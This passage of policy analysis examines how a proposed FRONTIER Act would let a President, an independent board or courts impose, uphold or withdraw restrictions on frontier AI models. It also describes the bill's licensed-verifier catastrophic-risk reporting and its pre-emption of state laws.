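Under the executive block, the Secretary would rarely make a decision the President opposed, because the President could tell the Secretary what to decide and fire a Secretary who refused. A loss in court would constrain the President more. He could appeal, but the Secretary couldn't impose another provisional order on the same conduct without materially different facts.

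The President could fire the board's members, but the four-vote rule would stop him from using the firings to revive a failed restriction. He could also try to fire a judge of the non-Article III court, though the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether he may. The judge's earlier ruling in Anthropic's favour would stand in the meantime, so the firing would give him influence only over the next case.

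If a life-tenured judge ruled against him, he could only appeal, return with better evidence or ask Congress to change the law. All three independent routes need a clause like the FRONTIER Act's ban on other methods to stop him from switching to an export-control letter. Preferably, the clause would depend on what an order does to American users, not on the reason an official gives for it.

A President who wanted to keep a dangerous model on sale would have an easier time, because on every route his officials could decline to act. Commerce could also withdraw a restriction that the board or court had just upheld. A judge's order would be harder to undo, but no one would be left to defend it if the government asked to end it.

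The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier, which would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. State attorneys general could opt in to receive these reports, so the Secretary couldn't keep a warning entirely inside the administration. But the verifier would work for the developer and be licensed by the Secretary's appointee. The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties of their own, so an attorney general who received a warning would mostly have to rely on general laws such as consumer protection.
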